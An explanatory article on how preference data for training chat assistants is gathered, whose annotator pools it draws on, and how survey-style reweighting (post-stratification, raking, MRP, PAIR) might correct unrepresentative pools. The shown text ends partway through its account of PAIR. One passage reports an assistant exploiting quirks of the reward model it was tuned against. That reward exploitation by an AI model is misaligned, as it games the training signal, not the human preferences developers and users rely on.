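# Can Reweighting or Synthetic Annotators Fix Unrepresentative Human Preference Data?

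## What is preference data, and who supplies it?

Preference data are records of which of two or more language-model replies a person judged better. Developers use them late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a vast body of writing. A model trained only to predict text reproduces whatever was in that writing, including abuse and errors, and nobody has written down a formula for a good reply. Most people can tell which of two replies is better, so developers collect thousands of these judgements and adjust the model towards what people chose. The people who supply these judgements are called annotators, and all the annotators for one dataset are its annotator pool.

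The pool of annotators seldom represents the public that the assistant serves. The obvious remedy is to recruit different people, but this is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the data afterwards using only the annotators they already have. Whether this can work depends on how training uses each judgement and what is wrong with the pool.

### From a choice to a tuned model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it and built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. A crowdworker (someone who takes small paid tasks online) chatted with a model and asked it for help with some piece of text. At each step the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest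 one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply on an eight-point scale, but training used only which of the two replies they preferred, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

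The choices then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old tool for ranking competitors from paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies, $r(x,y)$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If 70% of judgements favour $y_1$, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The formula has no term for the annotator, so each reply gets the same score for everybody, and where people disagree, that score depends on the mix of people in the data.

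Developers then tune the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The policy (the tuned model's rule for choosing replies) that strikes the best balance has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The starting model gives reply $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the tuned model gives it $\pi^*(y \mid x)$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the tuned model's probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds against another reply by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

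The penalty is needed because a reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned assistants against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting quirks of that particular model.

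Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the tuned model's probability of giving the reply divided by the starting model's. The other is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. That leaves a loss which a developer can minimise on the language model itself, and which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, write in essentially this form:

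$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_2$ the one they rejected, $\pi$ the model in training, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen reply, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected reply. The average counts every comparison equally, so someone who supplied a thousand comparisons has a thousand times the weight of someone who supplied one.

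### Who the annotators are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a dataset built to study how preferences vary from person to person, with an unusually full record of its annotators. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They surveyed participants about their background and values, then asked each for six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a set of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The top-rated model continued the conversation,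 giving two replies to rate at every further turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, each tied to a pseudonymous profile. Ratings convert easily into preference pairs, since the reply with the higher score can be treated as the preferred one.

PRISM covers many countries, but unevenly. The "75 countries" in its description are where participants were born. They lived in 38 countries, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain, where Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. About 59% of participants had a university degree. No participant reported living in India, China or Nigeria.

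Older pools are narrower. Kirk and colleagues gathered the demographics that several laboratories had published and set them beside their own:

| Dataset | People who gave details | Where they lived | White | Under 35 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 28 | US 100% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 19 of 40 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, elsewhere 39% | 32% | 74% | 0% |
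| Sparrow (DeepMind) | 533 | UK 100% | 81% | 48% | 3% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23%, elsewhere 51% | 65% | 50% | 7% |

The percentages in the upper rows are based on very few people. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, 22% of the annotators who described themselves is four people. The 28 annotators in the HH-RLHF row supplied more than 80% of that project's feedback. Sparrow's pool was far larger, but every participant lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, described the labellers OpenAI had hired and trained directly as "more likely to be White and American".

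Volunteer annotators are skewed in a different way. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) collected 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 unpaid contributors in 35 languages. They reported that 89.1% of annotators were male and that the median age was 26. Those figures seem to come from a form advertised on the project's Discord chat server, which received 270 answers, about 2% of contributors. Kilcher and colleagues expected active members to be more likely to reply. They also found that a small number of "power users" had supplied a large part of the data, which matters a good deal when the loss gives equal weight to each comparison instead of each person.

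Commercial developers' current practices are harder to see. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He adds that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. Many products also show their users two replies and ask which is better, so this data comes only from the users who choose to answer. Academic studies report more detail. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) lists the ages of its 1,095 participants, of whom 46 (4%) were in the oldest group, 60 and over.

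### Where error gets in

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that most of what survey researchers have learned over decades about how a set of answers can mislead also applies to labelling. Labelling is much like a web survey, since in both a person sees a prompt and picks from a few answers. But a survey estimates what share of a population holds a view on each question, whereas a labelled dataset is used to train a model to predict judgements on new items. The annotators for any single comparison therefore need not be representative, but the dataset as a whole should include the population's views. Teaching materials by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, relate the standard list of survey errors to the steps of a labelling task.

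Survey researchers call it coverage error when some people never had a chance to take part. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues wanted a similar number of people from each region of the world. They required fluent English and residence in the country of birth. Prolific had 6,584 workers in Africa who qualified, but all of them were in South Africa, so the study could not have recruited Nigerians living in Nigeria through Prolific.

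Others could have taken part but did not, or did so only briefly. Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but never started a conversation. The follow-up study *PRISM-X* returned to the same people two years later, and 530 took part again. We cannot tell from the remaining data alone whether people who drop out resemble those who stay.

The way a question is presented also affects the answers. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report an experiment with five layouts of one task, in which annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The share marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% depending on the layout. If demographic groups in a study saw different layouts, a seven-point gap could be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

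Annotators can answer carelessly even when the question is clear. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter divide answering into understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and matching it to one of the options. People take shortcuts at every stage, such as choosing the first acceptable option, and more of them do so as a task goes on. Eckman et al. cite a study in which annotators flagged fewer tweets as offensive or hateful the later the tweets appeared in the sequence. Lambert describes a related problem in preference data, where the opening words of a reply sometimes have a disproportionate influence on the choice.

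Changing who is in the annotator pool does not fix these last two sources of error. Even a perfectly balanced pool will give poor data if the question is vague and the screen is badly designed.

### What "unrepresentative" can mean

To call a pool unrepresentative is to run several claims together, and a repair may answer one of them and leave the rest untouched.

The target population is the people whose preferences the data are meant to represent. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter leave open whether this means a model's regular users or everyone it affects. These groups can differ widely. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to take clinical notes, which affect the patient even though the patient never uses the model.

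Some projects do not aim to represent the public. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the InstructGPT team as saying that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team also screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. A cross-section of the public would be the wrong pool for that purpose. Coyne contrasts this with projects that treat annotators as witnesses to some fact, such as whether a reply would hurt someone. A wide range of experience matters more than correct proportions in those projects. Proportions matter most when annotators are supposed to stand in for a population, either as evidence of what it thinks or because they have some right to decide on its behalf. Correcting a pool towards census figures makes obvious sense only in that case.

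Once the target population is fixed, researchers can work out which groups are underrepresented, provided the dataset records who the annotators were. Kirk and colleagues complain that many datasets include no annotator identifiers or demographics, and without them nobody can tell which judgements to give more weight. Researchers also need to count how many judgements each group made. A pool with the right number of older people still underrepresents their preferences if they each rated three replies and the younger members each rated three hundred.

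The missing people might have chosen just as the others did. An unrepresentative pool distorts the data only if whatever makes people likely to take part also makes them likely to judge in a certain way. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a keen cyclist, fed up with cars in the bike lane, who is more likely than most to sign up to label photographs of parking violations and also more likely to see a violation where others see none. They expect the link to be weak for fairly objective tasks and stronger for matters of opinion, which most preference comparisons are.

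PRISM gives some direct evidence that who answers matters. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, one model ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia, and another ranked seven places higher among those born in Africa. These figures should be treated with caution because only 60 participants were born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random draws of 100 people reshuffled the top ten considerably. Part of any difference may also come from people discussing different topics. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

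In a simulation, random groups of 100 US participants picked the model they rated highest, and each choice was judged by how well everyone else liked it. The choices of all-White groups were slightly better for the population as a whole than those of representative groups, but they left non-White participants worse off, a loss that an average over everyone would have hidden.

### Two repairs, and the alternative

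Reweighting gives some annotators' judgements more weight so that the pool matches the target population in make-up. In the simplest version, post-stratification, each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The other fix adds synthetic persona annotators, which are language models instructed to judge replies as a described person would, to stand in for people missing from the pool.

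Neither reweighting nor the use of synthetic annotators is standard practice yet. Survey researchers routinely adjust unrepresentative samples, but Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter write that machine-learning researchers "typically don't".

The alternative to reweighting and synthetic annotators is to recruit the people missing from the data. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on an early Google chat model, acknowledged that its crowdworkers might not reflect its users and listed broader recruitment and "some type of statistical estimation" as possible remedies. Recruitment need not cost much by the industry's standards. Payments to PRISM's participants came to roughly £14,850, while Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract for preference data at about $500,000. But platforms reach only some countries, and many people don't want to label data for AI models. Recruitment also has to be repeated. Lambert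 explains that preference data work best when annotators compare replies from the family of models being trained, so a developer who wants a representative pool has to assemble it again as the models change.

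## How do survey statisticians correct an unrepresentative sample?

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million replies to a postal poll on the presidential election and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The replies came mostly from the magazine's own subscribers and from people who owned cars or telephones, groups in which Roosevelt had fewer supporters. George Gallup and two other pollsters predicted the result reasonably well from much smaller but more representative samples, according to Wang, Rothschild and colleagues in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*.

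Pollsters have since gone back to unrepresentative samples, partly because random ones became hard to get. By one measure that Wang and colleagues cite, the response rate to American polls that dial random telephone numbers fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. Online surveys, meanwhile, can cost pennies per answer. Many polls now use opt-in samples of people who volunteered through adverts, reward sites or survey panels. Crowdwork platforms often recruit in a similar way, as Eckman and colleagues note, so pollsters' experience with opt-in samples is a fair guide to what reweighting might do for annotators.

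### Post-stratification and its cost

Suppose the target population is split evenly between groups A and B, but 800 of the 1,000 annotators come from A. All the annotators compare the same two replies. 70% of those from A and 40% of those from B prefer Reply 1, so its share of the raw votes is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%.

Post-stratification, which divides population share by sample share, gives A a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and B a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 560 votes for reply 1 from A now count as 350, and the 80 from B count as 200. Together they make 550 out of a weighted total of 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 55%. In general, the estimate is

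$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of people in group $j$ in the population and $\hat{y}_j$ is the estimated answer for that group.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Half of the result now depends on 200 people, and an unusual draw of those 200 does more damage than before. The statistician Leslie Kish devised the usual measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

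$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people, and $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640. The margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) grows from about 3.1 points to 3.9, which is a small increase compared with the nine-point error that weighting removes.

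The loss of precision grows quickly as a group becomes scarcer in the sample. With only 20 annotators from B, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would drop to 78. Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it measures lost precision but can't show whether the corrected answer is right.

### Raking

Most samples are off on several attributes at once. Post-stratifying on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region together requires a population count for every combination, and at least one respondent in each. Raking needs only the population totals for each attribute separately. It is the standard method at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) explain it in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*

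The procedure adjusts the weights until one attribute matches the population, then does the same for the next, and cycles through the attributes repeatedly. For example, a pool of 100 people might have 40 men with degrees, 20 men without, 20 women with degrees and 20 women without, while the population is 50% male and 40% of it has a degree.

| Step | Men | People with degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 60% | 60% |
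| Match sex | 50% | 58.3% |
| Match education | 46.9% | 40% |
| Match sex again | 50% | 40.5% |

Correcting the education totals makes the sex totals wrong again, but by less than before, and after a few more rounds both match. The combinations of sex and education may still be wrong. A raked sample can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates but too few women without degrees. Mercer and colleagues guarded against this by also raking on pairs of demographic attributes.

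### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Another approach weights each person by one divided by their chance of being in the sample. If the population in the A/B example is one million, a member of A had a 0.16% chance of joining the pool and a member of B had a 0.04% chance, so their weights are 625 and 2,500. Scaled so that the average weight is one, these become 0.625 and 2.5, the same weights as before.

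The designers of a random sample know each person's chance of being selected because they set it. With volunteers, researchers have to estimate each person's chance of taking part, and weighting by these estimates is called propensity weighting. Mercer and colleagues combined their opt-in sample with a large dataset built to resemble the US adult population, then trained a model to predict from a person's attributes which of the two they came from. Each respondent's weight was the estimated probability of coming from the population dataset divided by the estimated probability of coming from the sample. A model like this can use many attributes and pick up combinations that raking would miss.

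Weighting people by the inverse of their estimated chance of taking part can also produce enormous weights. Someone with an estimated 0.1% chance gets twice the weight of someone with a 0.2% chance, and few models are accurate enough to distinguish the two reliably. Statisticians often cap the largest weights for this reason, accepting some bias for a steadier estimate.

Mercer and colleagues also tried matching. They drew 1,500 people at random from the population dataset, found the most similar survey respondent for each, and discarded the other respondents. Matching works badly when no respondent resembles the person to be matched.

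### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Dividing a population into smaller groups makes the members of each group more alike but leaves fewer respondents in each. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) deals with this by estimating all the groups in one model.

Wang and colleagues tested it on an extreme case. During the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, they ran an opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample, compared with 47% of voters in the national exit poll, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65%, compared with 19%. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

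They corrected the answers in four steps:

1. They divided voters into cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. All the combinations came to 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell.
2. They fitted a regression that predicted a person's vote from these attributes. In simplified form, the probability of supporting Obama was $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{sex}} + b_{\text{age}} + b_{\text{race}} + \dots)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and $v_{\text{state}}$ is Obama's share of the state's vote in 2008. Each $b$ is an adjustment for one category, such as women or people over 65, and the model holds it close to zero when the category has few respondents.
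3. They used the regression to estimate support in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. They averaged the cells according to their share of the electorate, which they took from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

The estimate for a 70-year-old woman in Ohio therefore draws on data from women of all ages, older people of both sexes, and everyone in Ohio, a practice statisticians call "borrowing strength".

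On the day before the election, the corrected national estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 1.8 points. Among women aged 65 and over, who were presumably rare among Xbox users, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. Across 149 groups defined by two attributes, the median difference from the exit poll was 2.4 points. The largest differences were in small groups, such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll was also unreliable.

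This study is the most persuasive example of correcting a bad sample, but its conditions were unusually favorable. Wang and colleagues knew each respondent's party, ideology and previous vote, which together predict most people's next vote. They had hundreds of thousands of respondents, and they published their estimates after the election. Most preference datasets record little about their annotators, and nothing that predicts a choice between two replies as well as a person's 2008 vote predicts their 2012 vote.

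Those political attributes can correct for day-to-day changes in who answers polls. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, a related paper on the same campaign, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that campaign events changed who answered more than they changed how people intended to vote. Much of the apparent swing after the first presidential debate came from a change in the sample.

MRP also needs a separate model for every question. This works for an election poll with one question of interest, but it is harder to apply to preference data, where nearly every prompt is a new question and often only one person has answered it.

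### Two conditions for a correction to work

All of these methods need someone from every group to take part. If the pool contains nobody from B, the weight for B is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. MRP can fill an empty cell, but only by assuming that its members resemble people in neighbouring cells. The Xbox model could produce an estimate for 70-year-old women from Ohio without any in the sample, as long as the sample included some older people, some women and some Ohioans.

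The methods also work only if the participants in each group answer as the rest of the group would. When they don't, the problem is selection within groups. Suppose the 200 annotators from B are younger and more comfortable with technology than the rest of B, and 40% of them prefer reply 1, compared with 60% of the rest. Nearly everyone in B is outside the pool, so the true figure for the whole population is about 65%. The raw estimate of 64% was almost right by luck, and the correction to 55% has introduced a ten-point error, while the effective sample size is still 640.

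Mercer and colleagues cite two studies in which demographic weighting often reduced the bias in opt-in samples only slightly and sometimes increased it.

Weighting on more attributes makes the assumption easier to believe. If age and familiarity with technology explain why B's annotators differ from the rest of B, and the dataset records both, researchers can weight on them too. But they have to know the population's make-up on those attributes, and every added attribute makes empty groups and large weights more likely.

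### Why a larger biased sample can mislead more

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \mathrm{SD}(Y)$$

The left-hand side is the sample average minus the population average. On the right, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample and $\mathrm{SD}(Y)$ is the spread of answers across the population. Meng calls $\rho$, the correlation between whether a person takes part and how they answer, the data defect correlation.

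To derive the formula, let $R$ be 1 for everyone in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is then the population average of $R \times Y$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is $f$. Subtracting the population average of $Y$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives the middle term. The formula holds however people entered the sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

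In the A/B example, with a population of one million, $f$ is 0.001 and the spread is about 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.0057 is enough to produce an error of nine points. Few researchers would notice a correlation that small in any other setting, yet here it makes the raw data from 1,000 annotators no more accurate than a random sample of about 31 people.

Random sampling avoids this because it keeps the correlation to around $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of $N$ people, or 0.001 for a population of one million. When people choose whether to take part, the correlation can be larger. The error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$, so the same correlation produces a larger error in a larger population.

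More data of the same kind does not help much. With 100 annotators in the usual proportions, the A/B pool gives a raw estimate of 64% and a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 73%, which barely includes the true figure of 55%. With 10,000 annotators, the estimate is still 64%, but the interval narrows to 63% to 65%. The estimate is still nine points too high, but the narrower interval makes it look more reliable. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

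Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. He supposed that all the polls in the final weeks had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their combined answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, compared with the 0.06 points given by the usual margin-of-error formula.

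Weighting changes two of the terms. The correlation is now between the answer and each person's weight, which is zero for people outside the sample. The middle term becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+CV^2)/f}$, where $CV$ is the same measure of uneven weights as in Kish's formula. Weights therefore help when they reduce the correlation by more than they increase the middle term. Researchers can't check this from the sample alone, because it includes only people who took part, so they need a question whose true answer is known from another source.

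### Tests against known answers

In 2016, Mercer and colleagues tested how well raking, propensity weighting, matching and combinations of these correct opt-in samples. They bought three samples of over 10,000 Americans each from different companies and applied the methods to simulated samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on matters such as smoking, home ownership and voting.

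Without weights, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on age, sex, race, education and region reduced it to about 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christian identity cut it by roughly another 1.4 points. The best result of any method was 6.0, so about 70% of the original bias remained.

The choice of attributes mattered far more than the choice of method, and no elaborate technique beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Adding the political attributes helped most with political questions, where weighting on them and the demographics together cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6, but it slightly increased errors on personal finance. Sample size made almost no difference to bias. With raking on the full set of attributes, increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the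 average bias stayed at 6.3.

Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, so their results do not directly contradict the Xbox study. In both studies, corrections work when the recorded attributes are closely tied to the answer. A developer reweighting annotators by age and sex should expect something closer to the one-point improvement.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harder test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted how many adults had received a vaccine. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with that count:

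| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Invitations to Facebook users | Texts and emails to households on a census list | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses |
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Main weighting attributes | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party |
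| Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, a week of responses to the Facebook survey estimated vaccination about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The smallest survey was the only one whose confidence intervals usually contained the CDC figure, which they did in 10 of its 11 waves.

The Facebook survey's error came partly from not weighting on education or race. People without a college degree were underrepresented in the survey and less likely to have been vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight on both. Before weighting, only 14% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Weighting brought that figure to exactly 39%, yet its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 points. Weighting corrected the share of less educated people in the sample, but it did not make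 those who answered typical of those who didn't.

Bradley and colleagues then checked whether better weights explained the accuracy of Axios-Ipsos. They reweighted its late-March wave using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook scheme. Its overestimate rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the difference therefore came from recruitment, which included giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had none.

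Researchers who worked on the Facebook survey objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Meng's correlation, calculated this way, includes every kind of error, not just biased sampling, and that they had designed the survey for purposes such as tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure includes other errors, such as those from question wording. They disagree about trends because both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The comparison with Axios-Ipsos is also weakened because that survey asked its question differently, and because two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC figure too.

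Later work found similar errors elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India between May and September 2021. The larger one had a median of 25,000 responses a week and, after weighting, overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. The other, a designed survey about a tenth of the size, was 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. The errors were statistically significant in 29 of the surveys, and 24 of those were overestimates.

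### Respondents who are not who they claim to be

Reweighting also relies on people describing themselves truthfully. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 survey of 29,937 American adults from three opt-in samples and three panels recruited from random addresses, all weighted in the same way. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, it was about 11 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the panels. The opt-in samples were more accurate on one question, turnout in the 2020 election, which the panels overestimated by eight or nine points.

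Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward. In the opt-in samples, 19% of people who described themselves as Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of which were about rare experiences. On the panels, only 1% to 2% did so.

Pew has since tried to remove bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports that 10% of 11,114 opt-in respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Four trap questions of this kind flagged 18% of the sample. The share flagged was 22 percentage points higher among people who described themselves as Hispanic than among White respondents. Mercer attributes this gap to insincere respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps to qualify for surveys seeking Hispanic people.

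These false claims are especially damaging when a group is scarce and carries a large weight, because the weight also magnifies the judgements of people who don't belong to the group. Suppose 50 of the 200 annotators from B in the earlier example really belong to A and answer as A does. The pool's figure for B rises from 40% to 47.5%, and the corrected estimate rises from 55% to almost 59%.

Screening out bogus respondents helps, within limits. Before any screening, 7% of Mercer's respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Removing those who failed the trap questions cut that to 1%. An automated screening service cut it to 2% but would have rejected nearly half the sample. Matching respondents to voter records raised the share to 12%, because it removed many honest people who preferred not to give their name and address. All three methods also slightly worsened the survey's overestimate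 of support for the Democrats in 2024, because bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump, and their answers had partly offset that error.

Results from opt-in samples can look convincing even when the data are unreliable. A YouGov survey for the Bible Society attracted wide attention because it seemed to show young people in Britain returning to church. The society withdrew it in 2026 because of fraudulent responses, and YouGov apologised for the way it had applied its anti-fraud checks, according to YPulse's *Those headlines about Gen Z finding religion* (2026). YouGov is a serious polling company that has long used statistical modelling to correct its opt-in samples, as StatsChat's *Dangers of opt-in surveys* (2026) notes. The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample of over 3,000 adults, had found the opposite trend. OSV News reports that the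 share of 18-to-34-year-olds in that survey who were Christian and went to church monthly fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024.

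## How are annotators reweighted in preference training, and does it work?

A pollster uses weights when averaging answers. A developer who trains a model on preference data puts them into the loss instead, multiplying each comparison's term by the weight of the annotator who made it. For DPO this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\,\frac{\sum_j w_j \log \sigma(m_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of the annotator who made comparison $j$, and $m_j$ is the margin, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one.

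When many annotators compare the same two replies, weighted training works much like a weighted poll. In the A/B pool from the survey example, reply 1 got 64% of the raw votes and 55% of the weighted ones. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58, without weights and 0.20 with them. But in most preference data, only one person has judged each comparison, and the effect of weights is then harder to predict.

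### PAIR: copying the labels of missing groups

The simplest way to give a group more weight is to copy its labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, call their version Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). It starts from post-stratification and turns the weights into whole numbers of copies:

$$n_s = \mathrm{round}(K\,w_s) - 1$$

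Here $w_s$ is the post-stratification weight of group $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of extra copies of each of the group's labels. The constant $K$ scales all the weights so that they are close to whole numbers and none rounds down to zero.

Suppose six annotators of type A and three of type B have labelled a tweet, and the population is half A and half B. The weight for A is 0.5 divided by two thirds, or 0.75, and the weight for B is 0.5 divided by one third, or 1.5. Multiplying both by $K = 4/3$ gives weights of 1 and 2, so each B label gets one extra copy and the tweet now has six labels from each type. In the average loss, a label that appears twice counts as much as one with a weight of two. The copies add no information, and by Kish's formula the 12 labels have an effective sample size of only eight.

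Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that 15 people each had labeled for offensive language and hate speech. They kept 12 of the 15 labels and calculated the share of people who found each tweet offensive. They then simulated two types of annotator. Type A's probability of calling a tweet offensive was a fixed $\beta$ percentage points below that share, and type B's was $\beta$ points above it. With $\beta$ at 20, a tweet that half of the real annotators found offensive would offend 30% of type A and 70% of type B. They varied $\beta$ from 5 to 30 points and drew simulated labels from the resulting probabilities.

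They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on four versions of the data. The first had six A labels and six B labels per tweet, the second had six A and three B, and the third had nine A and three B. The fourth was the second version after PAIR had copied its B labels.

For offensive language, PAIR restored the model's calibration, measured here as the gap between its average predicted probability and the average share of people who found the tweets offensive. In models trained on the unbalanced versions, this gap widened as $\beta$ grew. That is expected, because a 6-to-3 mix lowers the average share by a third of $\beta$, or up to ten points. After copying, the gap was about as small as with balanced data.

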